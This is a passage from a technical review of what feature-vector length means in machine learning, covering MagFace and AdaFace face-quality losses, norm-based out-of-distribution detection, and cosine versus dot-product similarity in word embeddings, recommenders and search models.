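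Meng and colleagues prove that the best length is unique, and that it increases as the feature gets closer to the correct person's vector or farther from the others. They assume that training can set the length separately for each face, so experiments are needed to show whether a network can predict the right length for a new face.

### Tests of MagFace as a quality measure

Meng and colleagues sorted 100,000 images from IJB-C, a collection of photos and video frames, into eight groups by feature length and averaged the faces in each group. The average face showed more detail in the groups with longer features. This partly reflects pose, since frontal faces line up better than faces turned in different directions. On a dataset of frontal and profile photos, the most common length was about 34 for frontal faces and 28 for profiles. Images with lengths around 15 contained very noisy faces or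 no face at all.

A more useful test discards the images with the lowest quality scores and measures how often the system then fails to match two photos of the same person. If the scores are good, this error rate should fall steadily as more images are discarded. On three datasets, discarding by MagFace length generally gave the lowest error rates among seven methods. This held whether the matching used features from MagFace or ArcFace, so MagFace lengths also reflect which faces are hard for another model. One of the strongest competitors, SER-FIQ, runs each image through the network 100 times with random parts switched off, whereas MagFace gets the length from a single run.

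Feature length is also useful when a system has several photos of a person. The usual method scales each feature to length 1 before adding them, while adding the raw features gives longer ones more weight. On IJB-C, at a false match rate of one in a million, ArcFace recognized 85.7% of matching pairs and MagFace recognized 89.3%, or 90.2% with weighting by length. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, all three methods recognized between 95.7% and 96.0%.

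### AdaFace: deciding which hard faces to learn from

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) addresses a different problem. Some training images are too degraded for anyone to identify the person. If a loss emphasizes hard images, the network may learn to identify the people in degraded ones by their clothes or the image resolution. But hard images of good quality, such as a sharp photo from an unusual angle, are worth learning from.

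Kim and colleagues show that an angular margin changes how strongly each image affects training. Their formula for ArcFace simplifies to

$$(1-p)\,s\,\frac{\sin(\theta+m)}{\sin\theta},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct person. The fraction depends on the angle as follows:

| Angle to the correct person's vector | Margin +0.4 | No angular margin | Margin −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.60 | 1 | 0.25 |
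| 60° | 1.15 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |

AdaFace uses a positive margin for short features and a negative margin for long ones. This gives hard faces, which lie at large angles, relatively less weight when their features are short and relatively more when their features are long.

To do this, it measures how far a feature's length lies from the running average $\mu$, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

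$$\hat a = \text{clip}\left(0.33\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

The correct person's logit is then $s\,[\cos(\theta - m\hat a) - (m\hat a + m)]$, with $m = 0.4$. At $\hat a = -1$, where the feature's length is three standard deviations below average, the loss is the same as ArcFace. For a feature of average length, the angular margin is zero and the loss subtracts 0.4 from the cosine, as in the earlier CosFace loss. At $\hat a = 1$, the angular margin is −0.4 and the loss subtracts 0.8.

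MagFace instead gives long features the larger angular margin. It also lets the gradient change feature length during training, whereas AdaFace treats length as a constant, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by shortening its features. AdaFace therefore relies on blurred faces tending to have short features, rather than teaching the network to produce them. Kim and colleagues found this relation to be about equally strong in a network trained with ArcFace.

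For 1,534 training images, feature length had a correlation of 0.52 with the BRISQUE image quality score (reversed so that higher is better), so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Kim and colleagues had randomly cropped, blurred or recoloured some of the images. About 62% of the images with shorter features had at least one of these changes, compared with 38.5% of the rest, so the changes probably account for part of the correlation.

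Meng and colleagues describe ArcFace differently. In their plot, easy faces had features of widely varying length, and the faces farthest from the correct person's vector had to have fairly long ones. Both results can be true, because a sharp photo can be hard to recognize and the two groups measured different things. But they suggest that length under ArcFace is a poor guide to how recognizable a face is.

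AdaFace improved recognition most on low-quality images. On TinyFace, a set of low-resolution faces, it ranked the right person first 68.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for CurricularFace, an earlier loss that gives hard faces more weight as training progresses. On IJB-C, it recognized 96.9% of matching pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000, compared with 96.0% for MagFace.

To see how much of the gain depends on length, Kim and colleagues replaced it in the margin formula with other measures. They used a smaller network and averaged its results on surveillance video:

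| Method | Score on low-quality images |
|---|---|
| CurricularFace | 32.92 |
| AdaFace with BRISQUE | 34.55 |
| AdaFace with the correct person's probability | 35.17 |
| AdaFace with feature length | 35.40 |

Feature length performed best, but most of the improvement over CurricularFace remained without it. The comparison with BRISQUE is also somewhat unfair, because Kim and colleagues computed the BRISQUE scores before randomly changing the images.

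### Face quality in 2025 and 2026

The software for an international standard on face image quality now uses feature length. ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of the standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, in April 2025. *FaceOracle* (2025) explains that the standard distinguishes a unified quality score, which rates the whole image, from components such as lighting, pose and whether the mouth is closed. The standard's open-source reference implementation, OFIQ, computes the unified score with a MagFace network, according to *Face Image Quality*, a July slide presentation by Busch (2026).

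Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* lists passport photos, enrolment kiosks for the EU's Entry/Exit System and automated border gates among the standard's uses. A low score means a later match is likely to be unreliable, so an officer or a kiosk can take another photo.

*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) ran OFIQ on faces grouped by skin tone and found no noticeable difference in the unified score. Darker skin tended to get lower scores on two of the components, average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between an image's dark and light areas). Similar distributions of the unified score make it less likely that a fixed threshold would reject one group's photos more often, but they don't prove that the score predicts matching errors equally well for every group.

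Feature length alone may not be enough to judge image quality. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared feature lengths from AdaFace with three estimates of how useful an image is for recognition. Length increased with estimated usefulness among images with low estimates, but decreased with it among images with high estimates. An image with a long feature could therefore be anything from fairly poor to very useful. This result may not apply to the MagFace network in OFIQ, because AdaFace doesn't train length to reflect recognizability.

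Babnik and colleagues also tested BRISQUE, the score that Kim and colleagues used to validate length. Recognition errors became more frequent when the images BRISQUE rated worst were discarded, but rarer when images were discarded by an estimate of their usefulness. A correlation with BRISQUE is therefore weak evidence that length measures what matters for recognition. Babnik and colleagues' loss keeps AdaFace's formula but combines length with a ratio that compares a face's similarity to the correct person with its similarity to the nearest other person. They report better results than earlier methods on low-quality images and similar results on good ones.

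### Short features as a sign of an unfamiliar image

A classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object labels any picture as one of them, even a picture of something else. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs compute a score for each image and reject images that score below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts.

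The simplest length-based detector rejects images with short features. One reason to expect this to work is that the length of $f$ is the largest dot product $f$ can have with a vector of length 1, and so the highest logit that any class vector of that length could produce, whether or not the network has such a class. In 2023, Jaewoo Park and colleagues argued that feature length is equivalent to a confidence score and is typically smaller for unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, point out that the evidence for this came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

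The choice of layer also matters. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object. Unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block of layers, so their feature vectors overlapped in length with those of familiar images. Vector lengths from one block earlier separated the two groups much better.

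Each block of the network outputs many channels, each of which is a grid of values. Yu and colleagues set negative values to zero, compute the length of each channel's grid and average the lengths over the channels. To choose a block without using real unfamiliar images, they cut training images into nine squares and shuffle the squares, which destroys the object but keeps most of the fine detail. They then pick the block where the average length for the original images is greatest relative to that for the shuffled ones.

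| Network and training data | Chosen block | False positive rate | Best rate among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 13.5% | 28.7% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Last | 27.6% | 53.5% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | Last | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Second to last | 35.5% | 31.4% |

These averages hide large differences between types of image. With ResNet18, the method accepted only 7% of photos of house numbers but 63% of those of places. Several other methods did better on places. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to visual complexity. House numbers are simple images that activate few of the network's detectors, while a detailed scene activates many even if it contains none of the training classes. Length at these layers therefore partly measures how much detail an image has.

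Another experiment replaced the length of the final feature with the length from the chosen block, keeping the feature's direction. In ResNet18, this cut the false positive rate of the simplest confidence score, the highest predicted probability, from 50.6% to 35.6%. So the final length had been making the network too confident about unfamiliar images.

Another approach removes the pressure toward long vectors during training. In 2022, Hongxin Wei and colleagues proposed logit normalization, which divides the vector of logits $z$ by its own length and a constant $\tau$ before the softmax:

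$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_t/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/(\tau\|z\|)}}.$$

Doubling all the logits no longer changes the loss, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the logits' proportions. Müller and Hein describe related methods that scale features to length 1 during training but afterwards use their raw length to detect unfamiliar images.

### When unfamiliar images have longer features

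Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images do not always have short features. They compared ImageNet photos with photos from NINCO, a hand-checked dataset of objects outside ImageNet's classes. In a range of networks, the NINCO photos often had longer features than the ImageNet photos, while artificial images such as noise tended to have shorter ones. A detector that rejects images with short features would catch the noise but accept many of the NINCO photos, which are the harder and more realistic case.

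Their main subject was a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. It computes the average feature $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, then scores an image by its distance to the nearest class:

$$\min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c).$$

A large distance means the image is probably unfamiliar. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the features of a class would then all have nearly the same length. But in many networks, the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes.

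This variation made the detector treat short features as familiar. In the transformer SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein scaled the features of unfamiliar images without changing their direction. The detector accepted all of them as familiar at half their original length and rejected all of them at twice their original length. It even accepted a vector of zeros. This also explains why the detector often failed to flag plain single-colour images as unfamiliar, since they have short features.

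Müller and Hein scale every feature to length 1 before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance. For SwinV2-B, this lowered the false positive rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five datasets, the average rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization, and their feature lengths already varied little.

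These results show that length harms this detector, but length may still contain useful information. A detector could use it separately, for example by comparing it with the typical length for the predicted class. Müller and Hein's networks also differ from those of Yu and colleagues. Many are transformers, which usually apply a LayerNorm near the end, so differences in length may partly reflect direction, as they do after the final normalization in language models.

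Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) also discard length in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. They interpret a feature's direction as what the image contains and its length as the classifier's confidence. Their detector rejects images whose features are rare among the training images, so with raw features it could reject a perfect picture of a cat because the feature was unusually long.

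Scaling the features to length 1 improved detection of images that were very different from the training data. For an ImageNet ResNet50, the AUC was 0.98 on photos of textures, compared with 0.90 for the best other method. But on photos of plants and animals, it was 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the best method.

Cook and colleagues then compared the detector's estimates with the original lengths. For a CIFAR-10 network, images with longer features also had more common directions, and the classifier labeled them correctly more often. The detector's input did not include length, so direction must contain some of the same information about confidence.

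### Length when the loss uses only cosine

Self-supervised methods train image networks without labels. Many make two altered copies of each image and train the network to give the copies similar features, while keeping the features of different images apart. The loss usually depends only on cosines, so feature length should seemingly carry no information.

But training still changes length. If the loss depends only on the direction $\hat f$, its gradient with respect to the feature is

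$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \frac{1}{\|f\|}\left(I - \hat f \hat f^\top\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat f}.$$

The matrix in brackets removes the component along $f$, so the gradient is perpendicular to the feature. A step of size $\eta$ along a perpendicular gradient $g$ always lengthens the vector:

$$\|f - \eta g\|^2 = \|f\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2.$$

The factor $1/\|f\|$ also makes the steps smaller as the feature gets longer. If nothing else changes, length grows with the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling the length takes 16 times as many steps. Long features therefore turn more slowly, which can slow training.

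This calculation treats the feature as a vector that training moves directly, but training actually changes the network's weights. Still, it suggests why length could reflect familiarity. An image that resembles many training images shares the effects of many updates, so its feature grows more than an unusual image's does. Weight decay counteracts this growth by shrinking the weights.

In 2025, Andrew Draganov and colleagues studied feature lengths in self-supervised learning using theory, simulations and experiments. They found that changing the lengths could speed up or slow down convergence considerably, and that unexpected images tend to have shorter features. The loss does not train the network to encode confidence in feature length, so the relation between the two must be a by-product of training.

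The same mechanism may explain why Kim and colleagues found that length correlates with image quality under ArcFace, since that loss also depends only on angles. It could also explain why raw length still helps detect unfamiliar images after training with normalized features. Even if it explains both findings, length would not be a reliable signal in every network, because architecture, weight decay and the amount of detail in an image also affect it.

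## What cosine similarity loses by ignoring length

Search engines and recommender systems often store a vector for each item and compare the vectors by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, so it can rank items differently from the dot product, which also depends on their lengths.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of vector | 1.0 | 1.5 |
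| Cosine with the query | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dot product with the query | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Euclidean distance from the query | 0.63 | 1.20 |

Cosine similarity puts A first, but the dot product puts B first, as it does whenever B's vector is longer than 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33. Euclidean distance also depends on length, but it puts A first here, partly because A's vector is as long as the query's. Cosine similarity discards useful information if B's extra length reflects how informative the document is, but it removes a bias if the extra length only reflects how often B's words occur.

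### Length as a word's weight in a sentence

A simple way to represent a sentence is to average its word vectors. Longer vectors count for more in the average. In *Word Rotator's Distance*, Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters by scaling every word vector to length 1 before adding them up. They compared sentences by the cosine similarity of their vectors and correlated the results with human ratings from STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs.

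| Word vectors | Correlation, original lengths | Correlation, all lengths set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| word2vec | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| fastText | 0.70 | 0.56 |

For pairs of single words, cosine similarity usually did better than measures that use length. On MEN, a set of word pairs rated by people, cosine similarity between fastText vectors had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ratings, compared with 0.79 for the dot product and 0.69 for Euclidean distance. With GloVe vectors, the dot product and cosine did about equally well.

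So length is useful for weighting words but mostly unhelpful for comparing them. An earlier way of comparing sentences, word mover's distance, has this the wrong way round. It treats each sentence as a set of piles of earth, one per word, and finds the cheapest way to turn one set into the other. All the piles in a sentence are the same size, and the cost of moving earth between two words is the Euclidean distance between their vectors:

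$$\|w-w'\|^2 = (\|w\|-\|w'\|)^2 + 2\,\|w\|\,\|w'\|\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

Two words can be far apart in Euclidean distance just because their vectors differ in length. In word2vec, "noodle" is closer to "snack" (3.39) than to "pho", a Vietnamese noodle dish (3.52). Cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$, reverses the order, with "pho" at 0.43 and "snack" at 0.58.

Word Rotator's Distance makes each pile proportional to the length of the word's vector and uses cosine distance as the cost:

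$$\text{WRD} = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,(1-\cos\theta_{ij}), \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{\|w_i\|}{\sum_k \|w_k\|}.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount of weight moved from word $i$ of one sentence to word $j$ of the other. The amounts moved from or to a word must add up to that word's weight. In a sentence of two words whose vectors have lengths 3 and 1, the words get 75% and 25% of the weight. On STS-B, weighting words by vector length raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.66 to 0.68 for GloVe, from 0.67 to 0.71 for word2vec and from 0.64 to 0.69 for fastText.

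Much of this benefit may come from word frequency, because stop words have short vectors. When Yokoi and colleagues kept word mover's distance but used a formula to give frequent words less weight, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.75, well above those for Word Rotator's Distance with the original vectors. In another comparison using GloVe, removing stop words raised the correlation for word mover's distance from 0.52 to 0.70, while Word Rotator's Distance reached 0.54 with stop words included. The best results, 0.76 to 0.78, came from multiplying each vector by its frequency weight, removing directions that most vectors share, and then applying Word Rotator's Distance. The original vector length is therefore a fairly crude weight, and explicit frequency weights work better.

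### Cosine similarity is too low for frequent words

Ignoring length doesn't remove every effect of frequency. According to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, static vectors for words of similar frequency tend to have higher cosines than the words' meanings justify.

BERT has a different problem, which is that cosine similarity underestimates how often a frequent word has the same meaning in two sentences. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, using 5,423 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair share a word, and experts had labelled whether it has the same meaning in both. Zhou and colleagues predicted "same meaning" if the cosine between the word's two vectors was above 0.8, a threshold they tuned on the training pairs. For the most frequent tenth of words, the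 experts labelled 54% of the pairs "same meaning", but Zhou and colleagues' method predicted it for only 25%.

Cosine similarity still fell as word frequency rose, even with controls for the number of senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. The effect is moderate. Frequency alone explained 13% of the variation in cosine among pairs with the same meaning and, in a second dataset, 6% of the variation in cosine between different words.

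The more likely cause is the wider spread of a frequent word's hidden states. Discarding length is unlikely to be the cause, because BERT's hidden states have nearly equal lengths.

In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) averaged each word's BERT vectors over its contexts and found that more frequent words had longer average vectors, with a correlation of 0.38 for words other than stop words. They suspect that dividing by these larger norms makes the cosine between frequent words too small. But lengthening a vector multiplies its dot products by the same factor as its norm, so the cosine stays the same.

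Their correction can still work, because it depends on frequency and not on length:

$$\cos_\alpha(x,y) = \frac{\cos\theta}{\alpha_x\,\alpha_y}, \qquad \alpha_w = 1 + m\,(b - \log f_w).$$

Here $f_w$ is the word's frequency, and they fitted $m$ and $b$ to the training pairs, separately for stop words and other words. For a word that isn't a stop word and has a log frequency of 15, $\alpha$ is about 0.957. They divide the cosine between two of its occurrences by $\alpha^2 \approx 0.915$, which raises a cosine of 0.52 to 0.57, above their threshold of 0.545.

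On new pairs, the correction raised the share of same-meaning pairs found from 75% to 84%, but the share of "same meaning" predictions that were right fell from 64% to 61%. Lowering the threshold would also find more pairs and make more mistakes, so these figures alone don't show that the correction separates meanings better. Zhou and colleagues had already added frequency to a linear model that predicts human ratings from cosine similarity, and the variation it explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

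### Cosines that training leaves undetermined

Cosine similarity can also be arbitrary, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves for a type of recommender system. The system's data is a matrix $X$, with a row for each user and a column for each item, that records what each user has watched or bought. The model approximates $X$ by $XAB^\top$. The rows of $XA$ are the users' vectors, the rows of $B$ are the items' vectors, and the predicted score is the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector.

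Suppose that training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the product of the two matrices:

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2.$$

Both terms depend only on $AB^\top$. As in SGNS, we can therefore stretch one component of every item vector and shrink the same component of every user vector to match, without changing any prediction. Here is an example with one user and two items:

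| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted scores | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3, 2 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0.1) | (1, 10) | (1, 0) | 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| (2, 10) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 3, 2 | 0.995 |

If the vectors have as many components as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

Keeping the lengths doesn't solve this problem, because the rescaling generally changes the dot product of two items as well as their cosine, even though it leaves the dot product of a user and an item unchanged.

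Penalizing $\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2$ instead, which is similar to weight decay, solves the problem. A rescaling that shrinks one matrix enlarges the other, and only one balance between them minimizes the total. The solution is then unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines, so the cosines are well defined. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, the cosines between items looked very different depending on the penalty and the rescaling.

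Steck and colleagues also suggest training the model on cosine similarity from the start. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that requiring every vector to have length 1 removes the freedom to rescale. It argues that the problem comes from applying cosine similarity to vectors whose training didn't constrain their angles, and that Steck and colleagues go too far in implying that the measure itself is unreliable. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Steck and colleagues also say that cosine similarity is not the underlying cause.

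### Normalizing the query, the document, both or neither

If the choice of similarity belongs in training, there are more than two options. Cosine similarity normalizes both vectors and the dot product normalizes neither. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, also tested normalizing only one. With $q$ for the query's vector and $d$ for the document's, the four scores are:

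| Normalized | Score | For one query, ranking depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Both (cosine) | $\cos\theta$ | Angle |
| Query only | $\|d\|\cos\theta$ | Angle and document norm |
| Document only | $\|q\|\cos\theta$ | Angle |
| Neither (dot product) | $\|q\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$ | Angle and document norm |

Document norm here means the length of the document's vector, not its word count. Query norm can't change a ranking because it multiplies every document's score by the same positive number.

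Query norm does affect training, where the loss compares the score $s$ of the right document $d^+$ with the scores of all the candidates:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,s(q,d^+)}}{\sum_{d} e^{\alpha\,s(q,d)}}.$$

Feng and Watanabe set the loss scale $\alpha$ to 20 in their main experiments. If only documents are normalized, the exponent is $\alpha\|q\|\cos\theta$, so each query's norm acts as its own inverse temperature. The gradient with respect to the correct document's normalized vector has size $\alpha\|q\|(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that document.

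| Query norm | Gradient if the right document has cosine 0.8 | Gradient if the right document has cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 40.0 |

Feng and Watanabe say that queries with large norms receive larger gradients. In this example, that is true when the model ranks the wrong document first, but the gradient shrinks when the ranking is already correct. Longer vectors also lower the loss for queries that the model ranks correctly, while shorter ones lower it for queries the model gets badly wrong, as with the features of an image classifier.

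### Gains on unfamiliar search tasks

Feng and Watanabe fine-tuned Contriever, a search model based on BERT, on 82,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. They tested it on similar questions and on three groups of unfamiliar tasks. BEIR has 14 varied datasets, BRIGHT has 12 where finding the right document takes reasoning, and the multi-hop group has four where answering requires combining information. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

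| Test | Cosine | Dot product | Query normalized | Document normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | 57.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Multi-hop | 51.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 57.5 |

On similar questions, the choice makes little difference. The headline 72% gain is a rise from 7.4 to 12.7 on BRIGHT, a large increase from a very low score. Most of it comes from keeping the document norm, since the dot product, which also keeps it, does nearly as well as normalizing only the query.

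Question answering improved too. When a language model answered trivia questions from the top five retrieved documents, 32.3% of its answers exactly matched the reference with cosine retrieval, and 40.2% did when retrieval normalized only the query.

RetroMAE, another BERT-based model, also did better on all three groups of unfamiliar tasks with each alternative to cosine. It usually did best with only the document vectors normalized.

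Some of the advantage depends on the loss scale. Cosines can't exceed 1, so the scale limits how confident a model trained on them can become, whereas the other models can compensate with longer vectors. Feng and Watanabe chose 20 because cosine training did best there on similar questions, but its results on unfamiliar tasks kept improving at higher scales:

| Loss scale | BEIR, cosine | BEIR, query normalized | BRIGHT, cosine | BRIGHT, query normalized |
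|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.6 | 42.1 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 40.4 | 44.1 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| 40 | 42.8 | 43.7 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

(The figures for a scale of 20 differ slightly from those above, which are averages of three training runs.) At a scale of 30, the gap on BEIR almost disappears. A gap of about three points remains on BRIGHT, and this is the best evidence that document norm itself is useful.

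Feng and Watanabe tested this more directly by training with one score and ranking with another. Contriever trained with only the query normalized scored 33.4 when ranking used document norms and 27.3 when it used only cosines. In both models, the gain from keeping document norms tended to be larger on datasets where relevant documents had longer vectors than irrelevant ones, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.68.

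Normalizing only the documents during training also improved the vectors' directions. When Feng and Watanabe ranked by cosine, models trained this way scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher than models trained on cosine. The benefit may come partly from a higher effective loss scale, because cosine training at a scale of 30 reached 43.0 on BEIR, slightly above the best result with only documents normalized (42.6).

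They also tried to predict which side to normalize, using a measure of how uneven the loss surface is before training. The prediction was right for all three models they tested, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight. For Contriever, the two values differed by only about 2%.

### Where keeping length fails

The results were very different for Qwen3-0.6B, a general language model with no earlier training for search. After training on 82,000 examples, it scored 42.6 on BEIR with cosine similarity but only 15.4 with the dot product. On BRIGHT, the scores were 10.4 and 0.1.

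Feng and Watanabe suggest that such a model needs more data to learn how norm relates to relevance. But when they used 503,000 examples from a related MS MARCO dataset, the dot product did slightly worse on BEIR, at 13.4, while cosine rose to 44.8. Normalizing only the query also failed, scoring 21.1. Normalizing only the documents worked well, scoring 45.3 on BEIR and beating cosine on BRIGHT, 13.5 to 11.1.

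Unstable training is a plausible cause of Qwen's failure with the dot product. Under the dot product, the average squared gradient along the document norm was about ten million times as large in Qwen as in Contriever. Feng and Watanabe also chose the learning rate using cosine training and kept it for the other scores. The failure shows that replacing cosine with the dot product can ruin a model if nothing else changes, but document norms might still be useful in Qwen.

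Whether using length helps also depends on a model's earlier training. E5, a search model that ends in a normalization layer, scored 45.6 on BEIR with cosine similarity. When trained on the same 82,000 examples without that layer, it scored 26.0 with the dot product and no more than 30.4 with only the query or only the document vectors normalized. Cosine similarity also did best on BEIR when Contriever and RetroMAE started from random weights.

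### Tasks in which the two sides are interchangeable

Feng and Watanabe predict that cosine similarity will do best on symmetric tasks, which they define as tasks whose scoring treats the two sides as interchangeable. Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is one such task, but search is not.

Normalizing only one vector doesn't suit a symmetric task, because the score depends on which vector is normalized. If two sentence vectors have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.5, the score is 1.0 when the first is normalized and 0.5 when the second is. On STS-B, normalizing only one side cut Contriever's correlation with human ratings from 0.79 to about 0.4. The dot product, which is symmetric and keeps both lengths, did about as well as cosine, with 0.784 against 0.788 for Contriever and 0.750 against 0.749 for RetroMAE.

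Cosine had a clearer advantage in matching images with captions. CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together, ranked the right image first for 30.5% of captions with cosine and 25.8% with the dot product. CLIP was originally trained with cosine similarity, so training did not directly reward useful vector lengths. In smaller models that Feng and Watanabe trained from scratch, cosine also beat the dot product when each model used the same score in training and testing. In the third symmetric task, filling in missing facts in a database, cosine won in 14 of 16 settings and Euclidean distance won in the other two.

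The evidence that asymmetric tasks need length is weaker outside search. In film recommendation, cosine loses little if the loss scale is tuned for it. On MovieLens-1M, the dot product scored 5.35 and cosine 4.61 at a scale of 30, but cosine scored 5.46 at a scale of 10, close to the best result for any method at any scale (5.50). On the smaller MovieLens-100K, the best scores were 9.10 for cosine and 9.21 for normalizing only the user's vector, a difference well within the variation between runs.

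### Telling signal from frequency bias

Whether length is signal or bias depends partly on the purpose. If popular films have longer vectors, ranking by dot product will tend to favor them for everyone. This is useful for predicting what people will watch next, but unhelpful for finding films similar to a particular one.

In search, a document's norm is the same for every query, so it can only help if some documents are more likely to be relevant in general. Feng and Watanabe suggest, but didn't test, that detailed, specific documents may have longer vectors. This would fit their finding that relevant documents in MS MARCO, which are often short answers, don't tend to have longer vectors than irrelevant ones.

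When word frequency biases similarity scores, cosine similarity removes only the part of the bias stored in vector length. The part stored in direction remains, and it causes the low cosines for frequent words in BERT. Steck and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for popularity before or during training, for example by standardizing each column of the data or by drawing popular items more often as negative examples, as word2vec does.

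To test which part of length is useful, researchers could sort words or documents into groups of similar frequency, then repeat the task with two altered sets of vectors. In the first set, they would replace each vector's length with its group's average, which keeps the effect of frequency and removes everything else. In the second, they would divide each length by that average, which removes the effect of frequency and keeps the rest. If the group averages work as well as the original lengths, frequency explains the benefit. Explicit frequency weights work well for word vectors, which suggests that frequency explains much of the benefit there. Documents in the same group should also have similar word counts, because Contriever averages its token vectors, and averages over more tokens tend to be shorter.
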